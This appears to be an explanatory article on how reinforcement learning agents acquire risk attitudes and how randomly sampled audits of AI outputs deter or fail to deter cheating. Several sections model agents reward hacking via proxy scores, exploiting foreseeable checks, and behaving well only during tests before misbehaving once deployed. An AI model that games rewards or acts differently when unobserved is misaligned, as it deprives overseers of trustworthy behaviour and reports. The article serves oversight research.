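# Risk attitudes that agents learn from noisy, sparse and randomly sampled rewards

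## What does it mean for a learning agent to have a risk attitude?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards later. An agent has a risk attitude if it consistently favours or avoids actions whose rewards vary a lot. Designers sometimes want an agent to have one. For example, software that trades stocks should probably give up some profit to avoid ruin. But an agent can also learn an unintended risk attitude because its rewards during training were rare, noisy or random.

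Risk attitudes matter in practice for the oversight of AI systems. Checking everything a system produces is expensive, so developers have good reason to check only a random sample. Any shortcut the system takes is then a gamble that it won't be checked. The agent may take this gamble because the expected reward is higher, or because it has learned to prefer risk, and we need some definitions to distinguish the two.

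### How an agent learns from reward

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy, usually to maximize the expected reward, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise has an expected reward of 3. In tasks with many steps, the goal is to maximize the expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Many algorithms are designed to do this, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists value-based methods and policy gradients among the major families.

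A value-learning agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. Each time it takes an action, it moves only that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward it just received: new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate). With an old estimate of 2, a reward of 6 and a step size of 0.1, the new estimate is 2.4. If the step size shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action, the estimate is the plain average of the action's rewards so far. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but now and then it takes one at random so that it keeps learning about the others.

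A policy-gradient agent can adjust the probabilities of its actions directly, without such estimates. It samples an action and compares the reward with a baseline, often the average of other recent rewards. The difference is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The size of the update is proportional to the advantage, so with a baseline of 4, a reward of 6 produces twice as large an update as a reward of 5. In language-model training, the action is usually a whole written answer, and the baseline is often the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

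Neither of these basic update rules contains a term for spread. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) notes that the field generally assumes an agent that maximises the expected sum of rewards and is otherwise indifferent to risk. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014) point out in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that, in the standard theory, replacing every random reward with its average doesn't change the best policy. So if a trained agent does show a risk attitude, something in its training must differ from the textbook ideal. Perhaps it saw too few samples, or its designers changed the objective.

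### Equal averages, unequal spread

A clean test of an agent's risk attitude is a choice between two options with the same average reward. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (Udovichenko, Croissant et al., 2025) uses a sure reward of 0 and a fair coin that pays 1 or −1. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) presents the same choice as two levers. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the options, a risk-averse agent chooses the sure 0 more often, and a risk-seeking agent chooses the coin more often. Haupt and Narayanan call a learning algorithm risk-neutral if, in the long run, it chooses actions with the same average reward equally often.

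The gamble and the sure reward have to have the same average, because otherwise the agent's choice is ambiguous. An agent that takes a gamble worth 3 on average over a sure 2 may be risk-seeking, or it may just be choosing the option with the higher average.

Economists describe such preferences with a utility function u, which gives how much each reward is worth to the agent. The agent then maximises average utility instead of average reward. If u flattens as rewards grow, a loss of 1 lowers utility by more than a gain of 1 raises it, and the agent is risk-averse. If u steepens, the agent is risk-seeking, and if u is a straight line, the agent is risk-neutral.

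This leads to a single number that measures the attitude. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure reward that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the fixed value that a decision-maker uses to summarise a random one. A certainty equivalent below the gamble's average means risk aversion, and one above it means risk seeking. Udovichenko and colleagues work with a standard family of utility functions, the exponential ones, for which the certainty equivalent of a random reward X is

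CE(X) = −(1/α) × log E[e^(−αX)]

where E stands for the average and α sets the attitude: positive for risk-averse, negative for risk-seeking, with risk neutrality as α approaches 0. For the coin that pays 1 or −1, an agent with α = 1 has a certainty equivalent of about −0.43. It would rather lose 0.43 for certain than face the coin. With α = −1 the figure is +0.43, and the agent would turn down a sure 0.4 in order to gamble.

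One can also infer an agent's risk attitude from its behaviour, without knowing u. Delétang and colleagues trained five agents, each with a different built-in risk setting, to choose between an arm with a fixed payoff and an arm with a random one. They varied the payoffs from episode to episode, gave each agent twenty pulls, and recorded which arm it chose on the last. A risk-neutral agent should switch arms where the fixed payoff equals the random arm's average. The distance between that point and the agent's actual switching point is its risk premium, the average payoff it gives up for certainty or for risk. The premiums mostly moved with the settings, as intended. However, the agent set to neutral came out slightly risk-averse, although nobody had built that attitude in. The researchers' tentative explanation is noisy exploration during training.

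### Where the randomness comes from

Rewards can vary for quite different reasons, and only some of them are under a designer's control.

In some environments, the same action in the same situation can lead to different results, and the reward accurately reflects what happened. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for such environments, formalises one common case, an unreliable action channel, in which a random draw replaces the chosen action with probability α. Delétang and colleagues built a similar small grid world, where a strong wind pushed the agent in a random direction half the time. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each step spent in water gave a penalty of 1. Their risk-averse agent took the longest route, far from the water, while the risk-seeking one took the shortest route, along the water's edge. The risk-neutral agent took a route between the two and received the highest average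 reward.

Sparse reward is a separate difficulty. A robot might earn nothing until it has completed a long assembly. This need not involve chance, since the right sequence of actions may earn the reward every time. Chance enters through exploration. An agent that does not yet know the sequence finds it only occasionally, so its early record looks like that of a lottery player who nearly always loses. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) separates sparseness from noise. Reward machines are a tool for sparse rewards that depend on complex sequences of actions. Existing algorithms for learning them assumed that rewards were free of noise, and the paper presents an algorithm that does not.

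Rewards can also contain grading errors. A language model that writes code or solves mathematics problems often gets its reward from a verifier, which is a program or another model that grades its answers and sometimes makes mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) distinguishes false positives, where an incorrect solution earns a positive reward, from false negatives, where a correct one earns zero or less. For example, a set of software tests that misses a bug produces a false positive. In both cases, the answer's correctness is fixed and the error is in the grade. Some of these errors are barely random, because a verifier may miss the same bug every time and so give a consistently wrong reward.

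Finally, designers may create the randomness themselves by carefully grading only a random sample of outputs. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) train language models this way. Normally an output earns a proxy reward, an easily computed score that stands in for real quality. With probability p, an audit replaces that score with a more trustworthy one and subtracts a penalty if the proxy was inflated beyond a set tolerance. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) compares random audits of single coding answers with random audits of whole groups, and penalizes the cheating that the audits catch. Unlike with wind or faulty tests, the designer chooses both the probability and the penalty, and can raise one to make up for lowering the other.

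### The audit example

A stripped-down version of random checking shows what that trade does. Honest work earns 0. Cheating earns 1. A check comes with probability p, and a caught cheat keeps the 1 but pays a fine F. Cheating therefore brings 1 with probability 1 − p and 1 − F with probability p, which gives an average of 1 − pF. (Wang and colleagues' audits also take away the inflated score itself, so their rule is a little harsher than this one.)

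When pF = 1, cheating averages 0 for any p, the same as honesty, but its spread still changes with p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, measures this spread and equals p(1 − p)F² here. The table compares two such cases, with certainty equivalents calculated from the exponential formula for a mildly risk-averse and a mildly risk-seeking agent.

| | Rare, severe fine | Frequent, mild fine |
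|---|---|---|
| Probability of a check (p) | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Fine (F) | 50 | 5 |
| Reward for an undetected cheat | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for a caught cheat | −49 | −4 |
| Expected reward of cheating | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 49 | 4 |
| Certainty equivalent, risk-averse (α = 0.1) | −12.7 | −0.22 |
| Certainty equivalent, risk-seeking (α = −0.1) | 0.80 | 0.18 |

The risk-averse agent stays honest under both schedules, but the rare fine deters it far more. It would accept a sure loss of 12.7 to avoid that gamble, which can win it at most 1. The risk-seeking agent cheats under both schedules and prefers the rare fine. Making checks more frequent while keeping the average fine the same therefore deters the risk-averse agent less and the risk-seeking agent more. The risk-neutral agent is indifferent between cheating and staying honest at pF = 1, so it might cheat half the time or always. Seeing an agent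 cheat at pF = 1 is therefore weak evidence that it is risk-seeking.

### Three reasons to cheat under random checks

An agent may cheat because cheating earns more on average than honest work. With p = 0.02 and a fine of only 10, a cheat earns 0.8 on average against 0 for honest work, so any competent reward-maximiser will cheat. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) similarly assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this account, criminals differ from other people in their benefits and costs rather than in their basic motivation. Raising p or F until pF is above 1 would stop an agent that follows the average from cheating.

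Alternatively, the agent has misjudged a rare penalty. At p = 0.02, there is a 36% chance that fifty cheats in a row go unchecked. A value-learning agent with that history estimates that cheating earns 1 on average, when the true average is 0. A policy-gradient agent doesn't explicitly estimate the odds, but it makes much the same mistake because all its updates come from a sample with no fines. At p = 0.2, the chance of fifty unchecked cheats in a row is only about one in 70,000.

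The agent may instead value the gamble itself. After it has received many fines and its estimates are accurate, it still picks the option whose outcomes vary more.

Nobody can tell from a single choice whether an agent has misjudged a risk or is acting on its attitude to risk. Shen and colleagues show that one can always re-describe a risk attitude as a distorted probability. The risk-seeking agent in the table values cheating under the rare fine at 0.80. A risk-neutral agent would reach the same value if it believed the chance of a check was 0.4% instead of 2%. Research on people has the same problem. *Spillover Effects of Loss of Control on Risky Decision-Making*, a psychology paper, traces differences in risky behaviour to how people perceive a risk and how willing they are to bear it, and popular tests mix the two. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, for instance, people pump up a balloon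 that may burst at any moment, without being told the odds. De Groot and Thurik (2018), in *Disentangling Risk and Uncertainty*, object that such a task measures how people deal with unknown probabilities rather than their attitude to known ones. They reviewed 350 articles that used this task or a common questionnaire and found that only 7.1% drew the distinction properly.

One test holds the average penalty pF at 1 and varies the spread, by moving from the rare fine to the frequent one, to see whether the rate of cheating changes. An agent that tracks the true average has no reason to respond. If cheating drops, the cause is probably misjudgement or preference, and two more tests can help to tell them apart. The first is to tell the agent the odds, or to let it meet so many fines that its estimates must be about right. Misjudgement should then fade, while a real preference should not. The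 second is to remove the rare event. A fair coin that pays 7 or −7 has a variance of 49, and one that pays 2 or −2 has a variance of 4, the same as the two fines, but neither coin has an unlikely outcome to overlook. An agent that merely underrates rare penalties should treat both coins like a sure 0, whereas one that likes spread should choose the coin with the larger payoffs. The coins could still miss an agent that likes spread only when it comes as frequent small wins and a rare disaster, which is the kind of gamble that rare checks create.

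## Does checking only a random sample change what an agent is rewarded for?

Whether random checks change an agent's incentives depends on how unchecked outputs are rewarded. If they receive nothing, and the rewards for checked outputs are scaled up proportionally, every action has the same expected reward as under full checking. If unchecked outputs are instead rewarded using a score that is easier to compute, the agent can gain by raising that score rather than doing better work. This happens in the audit example, where an unchecked cheat keeps its reward of 1.

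### Paying only for checked outputs

Suppose an output deserves a reward of r, which only a check can reveal. The designer checks with probability p, pays r/p for a checked output and pays nothing for an unchecked one. The expected reward is

p × (r/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = r

If each checked output's reward is divided by p, its probability of being checked, then with p = 0.1 an output worth 6 receives 60 one time in ten. Statisticians use the same correction in surveys. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) weighted each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection to estimate a population total. The chances can differ between items, so a developer could check suspicious outputs more often without distorting the expected reward, provided each reward is divided by that output's own probability of being checked.

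The cost is a wider spread. The average of the squared reward is p × (r/p)², or r²/p, and subtracting the square of the average gives

variance = r²/p − r² = r²(1 − p)/p

For the output worth 6, the reward has a variance of 324 at p = 0.1, or a standard deviation of 18 around an average of 6. At p = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 60.

The expected policy gradient doesn't change either. Write π(a) for the probability that the policy gives to action a, and ∇log π(a) for the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make that action more likely. Let C be 1 if someone checks the output and 0 if not. Averaged over actions and checks, the update is

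E[(C/p) × r × ∇log π(a)] = E[r × ∇log π(a)]

This holds because C averages p whatever the action, so C/p averages 1 and drops out. The agent learns the same thing on average, but from noisier updates.

The designer can remove much of this noise by subtracting the baseline before dividing by p. Suppose again that an output is worth 6, with a baseline of 4 and p = 0.1. If the designer divides first, the output has an advantage of 56 when checked and −4 when unchecked, so training makes this good output much more likely one time in ten and slightly less likely the other nine. If the designer subtracts first, the advantage is 20 when the output is checked and 0 when it isn't, so an unchecked output doesn't change the policy. The average advantage is 2 either way, but subtracting first reduces the variance from 324 to 36.

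All of this assumes a risk-neutral agent and an algorithm that uses rewards unaltered. (Some algorithms clip very large rewards, which would reduce the rare payment of r/p and make its average too low.) An agent with a risk attitude would still rank outputs correctly if each has a fixed true reward, since a higher r increases the payment without changing its probability. But when the true rewards are uncertain, an agent with the exponential utility function and coefficient α ranks its options as an agent with coefficient α/p would under full checking, because every payment it might receive is 1/p times as large. Random checking can therefore greatly magnify an existing risk attitude, though it doesn't create one. For example, suppose a mildly risk-averse agent with α = 0.1 is choosing between an answer surely worth 1 and an answer worth 2.2 or 0 with equal chances. Under full checking, it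 values the uncertain answer at 1.04 and chooses it. At p = 0.02, its effective coefficient is 5, so it values the uncertain answer at 0.14 and chooses the sure one.

### The origins of randomly sampled oversight

In AI safety, the idea of scoring a random subset goes back to early blog posts by Paul Christiano, who wanted a way to supervise systems that make decisions faster than people can review them. In *human in the counterfactual loop*, the system flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. If the coin comes up heads, which might happen 0.001% of the time, the system consults a person, who can answer long after the decision. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say and acts on that prediction. At this rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day would consult a person about ten times a day. Christiano would keep the probability above zero because the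 human reviewers have to stay in practice and the predictor may need some real answers to learn from. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, a grant summary, lists $50,000 for Christiano to study the approach.

Christiano then applied the idea to ordinary machine learning in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a post on the website Arbital. People label a random subset of the cases that a deployed system handles, and the system keeps training on them. The subset is drawn after the system has made its decisions, so any case may be used for training. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't tell the training cases from the others, and a system that behaves well on the training cases should behave well on the rest. Christiano wrote that he would be surprised if anyone ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to make the draw unpredictable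 enough.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, proposed a similar scheme for a different reason. He worried that a very capable oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, might choose its answers to manipulate its readers. He posted a first draft of some safer designs, *Three Oracle designs*, in July 2016. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes one of them, the counterfactual oracle, in full. With some small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0 before anyone reads the answer, so manipulating readers earns it nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't divide the reward by the probability of erasure, but this only shrinks every expected reward by the same factor, so the best answer stays the same.

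They tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling. A company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a company heading for a profit of 6, with a published prediction of 6, would make 7.8. The network learned only from erasures, and its error there fell to zero. Its error on published predictions stayed above zero, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody read them. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published predictions could have correctly predicted 10.5 for the same company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The checks rewarded the intended answer, but unchecked predictions were published, and publication changed the outcome. Grading a copy of a finished piece of code wouldn't have this problem.

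*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) points out the link between the two proposals. In machine-learning terms, an erasure means that the current episode has become a training episode. Dai also lists problems that random selection doesn't solve, including that training may produce a model that pursues something other than a good score on the current episode, even if the score is right.

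### Paying for unchecked outputs with a proxy

Developers who train a system on millions of outputs would rather not throw away the unchecked ones. It is tempting to pay for those with a proxy reward, such as the score from an automatic grader, and to use the expensive check only for the sample. If the proxy gives an output g and a check would give it r, the expected reward is

p × r + (1 − p) × g = r + (1 − p)(g − r)

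The agent is now trained on a mixture of the true reward r and the proxy g, and at p = 0.02 the proxy has 98% of the weight. The extra term (1 − p)(g − r) rewards the agent for making outputs look better than they are. Further training doesn't remove this term, because it is part of the expected reward, and more data only helps the agent find outputs that increase it.

Suppose honest work scores 1 on both the proxy and the check, while cheating scores 2 on the proxy and 0 on the check. If the developer checks a share p of outputs, cheating averages 2(1 − p), which beats honest work unless the developer checks at least half of them. A penalty for caught cheats lowers this threshold. With a penalty of 48, checking 2% of outputs makes the averages equal, since 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 48 = 1. Wang, Du and colleagues' audits of language models, described above, combine a proxy, a check and a penalty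 in this way.

Checks in this design supply some correct reward and also act as a deterrent. When p is low, they supply so little correct reward that the design depends almost entirely on deterrence.

### Trading frequency against severity

The economist Gary Becker analysed this trade in a 1968 essay on crime. If the chance of conviction rises and the punishment falls in proportion, so that the expected punishment stays the same, a risk-seeking offender commits fewer offences and a risk-averse one commits more. Becker noted a common view that likelier conviction deters people more than harsher punishment does. He argued that if this is true, offenders must be risk-seeking, at least over the relevant range.

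*Income Tax Evasion* (Allingham and Sandmo, 1972) applied the approach to a taxpayer who chooses how much income to hide. In the model, the taxpayer hides some income whenever the audit probability times the penalty rate is below the tax rate. With a tax rate of 30% and a penalty of 60% of any hidden income, the authorities would have to audit half of all returns before this taxpayer declared everything. Risk aversion limits how much the taxpayer hides, but it doesn't change that threshold, because even a risk-averse person is almost risk-neutral about a very small gamble. Similarly, an agent that can choose how many corners to cut would presumably cut at least a few whenever doing so raises its expected reward.

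*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) presents a more recent model with the same structure as the audit example. In both, a false claim is worth the payment minus the audit probability times the penalty. The paper mentions two real penalties that fit this model. Virginia charges toll evaders the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100, so at the maximum fee, evading a $5 toll pays on average if the chance of being caught is below about 1 in 21. China's export-control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, so deterring them requires checking between 10% and 20% of shipments.

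These thresholds are for risk-neutral agents. For others, the certainty equivalent of cheating has to fall to 0 or below. In the audit example, the rare, severe fine deters the risk-averse agent better, and the frequent, mild one deters the risk-seeking agent better. The exponential formula explains why. For the risk-averse agent with α = 0.1, the rare fine gives

CE = −10 × log(0.98 × e^(−0.1) + 0.02 × e^(4.9)) = −10 × log(3.57) ≈ −12.7

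The loss of 49 produces the exponent of 4.9, and this one unlikely outcome accounts for three quarters of the sum inside the logarithm. For the risk-seeking agent, with α = −0.1, the exponents change sign, and the same loss adds almost nothing to the sum.

Setting the certainty equivalent to 0 and solving for F gives the smallest fine that removes the incentive to cheat:

F = (1/α) × log(1 + (e^α − 1)/p)

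| Agent | Fine needed at p = 0.02 | Fine needed at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (α = 0.1) | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Risk-neutral | 50 | 5 |
| Risk-seeking (α = −0.1) | No fine is enough | 6.5 |

No fine can deter the risk-seeking agent in this model at p = 0.02. Each increase in the fine matters less to it than the last, and the total effect is limited, so even an infinite fine would leave it valuing cheating at 0.80. When p is below about 0.095, the designer has to check more often to deter it. The exact cut-off depends on the exponential utility function, but the problem should arise for any agent whose dislike of losses levels off in this way.

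Raising penalties is usually cheaper than checking more often. *The Optimal Tradeoff between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1979) found that if people are risk-neutral and checks cost money, society does best with the largest possible fine and correspondingly few checks. If people are risk-averse, a smaller fine and more frequent checks may be better, because the risk of a huge fine is itself a burden. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds a similar problem with payments to an AI agent. The client can usually improve slightly on any contract by inspecting less often and scaling up the payments, so there may be no best contract. Contracts with extremely rare inspections and huge payments would be useless in practice, so the paper also studies versions of the problem that rule them out.

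### When the checker also responds to incentives

So far the designer has picked p and kept to it. In the inspection game, a standard model in game theory, the inspector makes no such commitment. The inspector decides how often to check, and pays for each check, while the other player decides how often to cheat.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the game to a pair of language models. One model, the solver, produces answers, and the other, the auditor, decides whether to check them. The solver gains Ω from misbehaving, and a caught solver receives r_M instead of the r_A it would otherwise receive. Neither player can settle on one fixed action. If the solver never cheats, the auditor saves money by never checking, and if the auditor never checks, the solver gains by cheating. The only equilibrium has both of them randomizing, with

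probability of a check = Ω/(r_A − r_M)

In the audit example, Ω is 1 and r_A − r_M is the fine F, so the equilibrium rate of checking is 1/F. A fine of 5 leads to checks on 20% of outputs, and a fine of 50 leads to checks on 2%. These are the two schedules in the previous section's table, but here they result from the equilibrium without anyone designing them.

A larger penalty lowers the rate of checking because the auditor also responds to it. Suppose the fine rises from 5 to 50 while the auditor still checks 20% of outputs. The average reward for cheating is now −9, so the solver stops cheating. The auditor then finds no cheating, and each check only lowers its own reward, so it checks less. Once it checks fewer than 2% of outputs, the average reward for cheating becomes positive.

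The rate of cheating depends on the auditor's rewards. Suppose the auditor loses 1 point for each check and gains 10 for each cheat it catches, with no extra penalty for checking honest work. It is then indifferent between checking and not checking when one output in ten is a cheat, whether the fine for cheating is 5 or 50. To reduce cheating in equilibrium, the designer has to lower the auditor's penalty for checking or raise its reward for a catch.

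The solver's risk attitude changes the equilibrium rate of checking. With a fine of 50, a risk-averse solver (α = 0.1) is indifferent when the auditor checks about one output in 1,400, while a risk-seeking solver (α = −0.1) is indifferent when the auditor checks about one in ten.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that players who learn gradually generally don't converge to this equilibrium, so real training may never reach it. The researchers therefore adjust the rewards during training to keep the solver honest with few checks. In coding experiments, this reduced false answers by up to 52%.

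Das and colleagues get the opposite result about penalties. In their model, the designer commits to audit probabilities in advance, and a larger penalty can only help. The two results are compatible because a harsher fine can't make a designer worse off if they can't cut back on checks when cheating drops. A training run with a fixed p in its code is close to this case, while the inspection game describes a developer who lowers p after every month in which checks find no cheating.

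### Keeping the draw secret

Letting the agent know p does no harm, and deterrence may depend on it. But the agent must not know before it acts whether its output will be checked. If it could foresee every check in the audit example, it would cheat only when no check was coming. At p = 0.02 it would earn 0.98 on average, however large the fine. Paying only for checked outputs doesn't solve this. Foresight would then earn the agent nothing extra, but training would give it no incentive to behave well when it knew it wouldn't be checked.

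According to *Blindfold* (2026), *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows that random checks deter a reward-maximizing agent only if it can't find out before it acts whether it will be checked. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) applies this idea to auditing. It describes a scheduler that chooses the most useful audits within a budget and then randomizes which claims they cover, on the grounds that predictable audits are useless against an agent that games the system.

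Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, show in a model of tests before deployment that uncertainty about whether it is being tested can discipline an agent even without fines. A misaligned agent gains R if it misbehaves once deployed, loses 1 if it is deployed and behaves well, and gets 0 if it is never deployed. If it can tell tests from real work, it passes the tests and then misbehaves, so the tests are useless. If it can't, it has to behave the same way in both. To be deployed, it would accept behaving well with a probability of up to R/(R + 1), which is 80% for R = 4.

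A developer can create this uncertainty by erasing the agent's memory between tests, or by letting it remember everything but drawing the number of tests at random. The random number works only if the developer commits to it in advance, because the scheme sometimes requires deploying an agent that has had no revealing test. Without that commitment, the developer would back out if the risk looked too high, and the agent could anticipate this. Chen and colleagues find that testing is then no better than deciding on prior suspicion alone.

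## Why do many learners come to avoid options with noisy rewards?

Many learners come to avoid noisy options because their own choices determine what they learn about. After a bad result from an option, a learner chooses that option less often and so collects less of the evidence that would show the result was bad luck. Noisier options give very bad early results more often, so learners end up choosing them less even when their average reward is just as high.

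### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this mechanism the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat. As *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* retells the story, the cat once sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided even cold ones. March had already shown in simulations in 1996 that learners who turn away from options with poor results can become risk-averse or risk-seeking. Denrell and March argued that the learning process itself can produce behaviour usually attributed to a cautious character or culture.

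An agent faces the earlier choice between a sure 0 and a fair coin that pays 1 or −1. It values each option at its average reward so far, never experiments, and takes the coin as long as the coin's average is at least 0. If the first toss gives −1, the agent switches to the sure 0, and its estimate for the coin stays at −1 although the true average is 0. If the first toss gives 1, the agent keeps taking the coin, and further tosses tend to pull the estimate down towards 0. Eventually losses outnumber wins, the estimate falls below 0, and the agent leaves the coin in this case too. The chance that the agent is still taking the coin is 25% after 10 tosses, 8% after 100 and 2.5% after 1,000.

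A learner can come to undervalue an option without abandoning it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of a learner that just takes fewer samples after a bad start. The option's rewards follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two samples, then ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. A first average of 1 is expected to shrink to 1/6, because the lucky samples make up only 2 of the final 12. A first average of −1 is expected to shrink only to −2/3, because the unlucky samples make up 2 of the final 3. Over all possible starts, the expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with an average below 0. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias is five times as large.

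Denrell proves that this holds for any reward distribution. If a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample, the final average is too low in expectation, though the bias shrinks as samples accumulate. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves a similar result for many standard algorithms that choose repeatedly between options. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) adds that the result applies only when the option and the stopping time are fixed in advance. An analyst who picks the option with the highest average, or stops collecting data when the results look good, may instead overestimate the option's mean reward.

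More careful learning doesn't necessarily remove the effect. In Denrell's model, Bayesian learners, which weigh the evidence against a prior belief, are right on average. But when the prior and the rewards both follow bell curves, more than half of these learners end up believing that the option is worse than a typical option of its kind. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2007) shows that a risk-neutral learner that follows an optimal learning policy may still come to prefer a sure reward to a symmetric gamble with the same average. This is because testing an option that looks bad means giving up reward, so at some point it makes sense to stop.

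The strength of the effect depends on how sharply the learner reacts. In the simulations of *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, risk aversion is prominent when each new reward moves the learner's estimate a lot, or when the learner nearly always takes the option that looks best. Denrell and March likewise find that slower or less precise learners take more risks, but these learners also stay longer with options that really are bad. *Learning to deal with risk* simulates two economic models of learning that strengthen rewarded choices without estimating each option's mean reward, and these learners also become risk-averse on average.

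### A proof for a common algorithm

The ε-greedy algorithm, a standard form of value learning, picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest average reward so far. Haupt and Narayanan proved that under certain conditions it is perfectly risk-averse, meaning that the probability that it chooses the least risky of the best actions tends to 1. A risk-neutral algorithm, by their definition, ends up choosing equally good actions equally often. Under the theorem's conditions, an ε-greedy agent that chooses between the coin and the sure 0 therefore ends up taking the sure 0 almost every time.

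The theorem requires ε to shrink towards 0, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite, so that the agent never stops experimenting. Setting ε = 1/t in round t meets both conditions. One of the best actions must also give a fixed reward, and the other actions must have continuous, symmetric reward distributions, although the proof also works for the coin. The symmetry condition matters because a gamble that usually wins a little and rarely loses a lot can attract a learner instead.

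The proof follows the coin's running total, which is the sum of its rewards so far. Since the other option always gives 0, the agent prefers the coin when this total is positive and avoids it when negative. Each toss moves the total up or down by 1 with equal probability, so the total is a random walk. It moves in almost every round while it is positive, but while it is negative it moves only if the agent experiments and happens to pick the coin, which has a probability of ε/2 in each round.

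Haupt and Narayanan then show that the last time the total crossed zero tends to lie further and further in the past as the rounds go by. If the total is positive now, it has stayed positive since then, through almost as many tosses as there were rounds. This is unlikely, because the chance that a fair random walk stays positive for n steps is roughly 1/√(πn) for continuous rewards, or about 6% for 100 steps and 2% for 1,000. A negative total can easily last for just as many rounds, because few of those rounds involve a toss. The probability that the total is positive therefore tends to 0.

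When ε stays fixed, a different argument lets us calculate how often the coin looks better than the sure 0. The coin is fair, so the expected total from tossing it is always 0, however the agent decides when to toss. The total's typical distance from zero is proportional to the square root of how often the agent tosses. With ε = 0.1, the agent tosses in 95% of rounds when the total is positive and 5% when it is negative, so positive totals are typically √(95/5), or about 4.4, times as far from zero as negative ones. To keep the expected total at 0, negative totals must be about 4.4 times as common. In the long run, the coin therefore looks better only about 19% of the time, and this share falls towards 0 as ε shrinks.

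### Two ways to restore neutrality

Haupt and Narayanan's first correction gives more weight to rewards from actions that the agent was unlikely to choose. It divides each reward by √π, where π now stands for the probability that the agent chose that action. When the coin looks worse, the agent with ε = 0.1 tosses it with probability 0.05, so a reward of 1 from that toss counts as about 4.5. When the total is below zero, it still changes rarely, but in larger steps. The variance added per round is π × (1/√π)² = 1 whether the total is above or below zero, so the total is equally likely to be positive or negative.

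The more familiar correction divides by π itself, just as a designer who rewards only checked outputs divides those rewards by the probability of a check. This makes the estimate of the average reward unbiased. But it adds a variance of 1/π per round, so the total moves faster when the agent is avoiding the coin, and the imbalance reverses. In Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, this agent became risk-seeking. The table gives the long-run figures for the coin with ε = 0.1, calculated with the same balancing argument.

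| How a reward r counts | How often the coin looks better | How often the agent takes the coin |
|---|---|---|
| r (ordinary average) | 19% | 22% |
| r/√π | 50% | 50% |
| r/π (unbiased estimate) | 81% | 78% |

The second correction makes the agent optimistic about options it has rarely tried by adding a bonus of ρ√(log t / N) to each option's average, where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the agent has taken that option, and ρ sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds an agent has tried the coin once and lost, and has taken the sure 0 the other 999 times. With ρ = 2, the coin's score is −1 + 5.3 = 4.3, against about 0.17 for the sure 0, so the agent goes back to the coin. An option's bonus keeps growing until the agent tries it again, so an early underestimate can't last. Haupt and Narayanan show that if ρ is large enough, the agent ends up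 taking all the equally good options equally often, however many there are.

The bonus equalizes the agent's choices, but the agent's estimates remain slightly too low. In *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) calculate this bias for UCB1, a standard algorithm with this kind of bonus. For two equally good options whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives an underestimate of about 0.13 standard errors after 1,000 rounds and still 0.10 after a million. A larger bonus reduces the bias but makes the agent choose inferior options more often.

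### What happens outside the theorem's conditions

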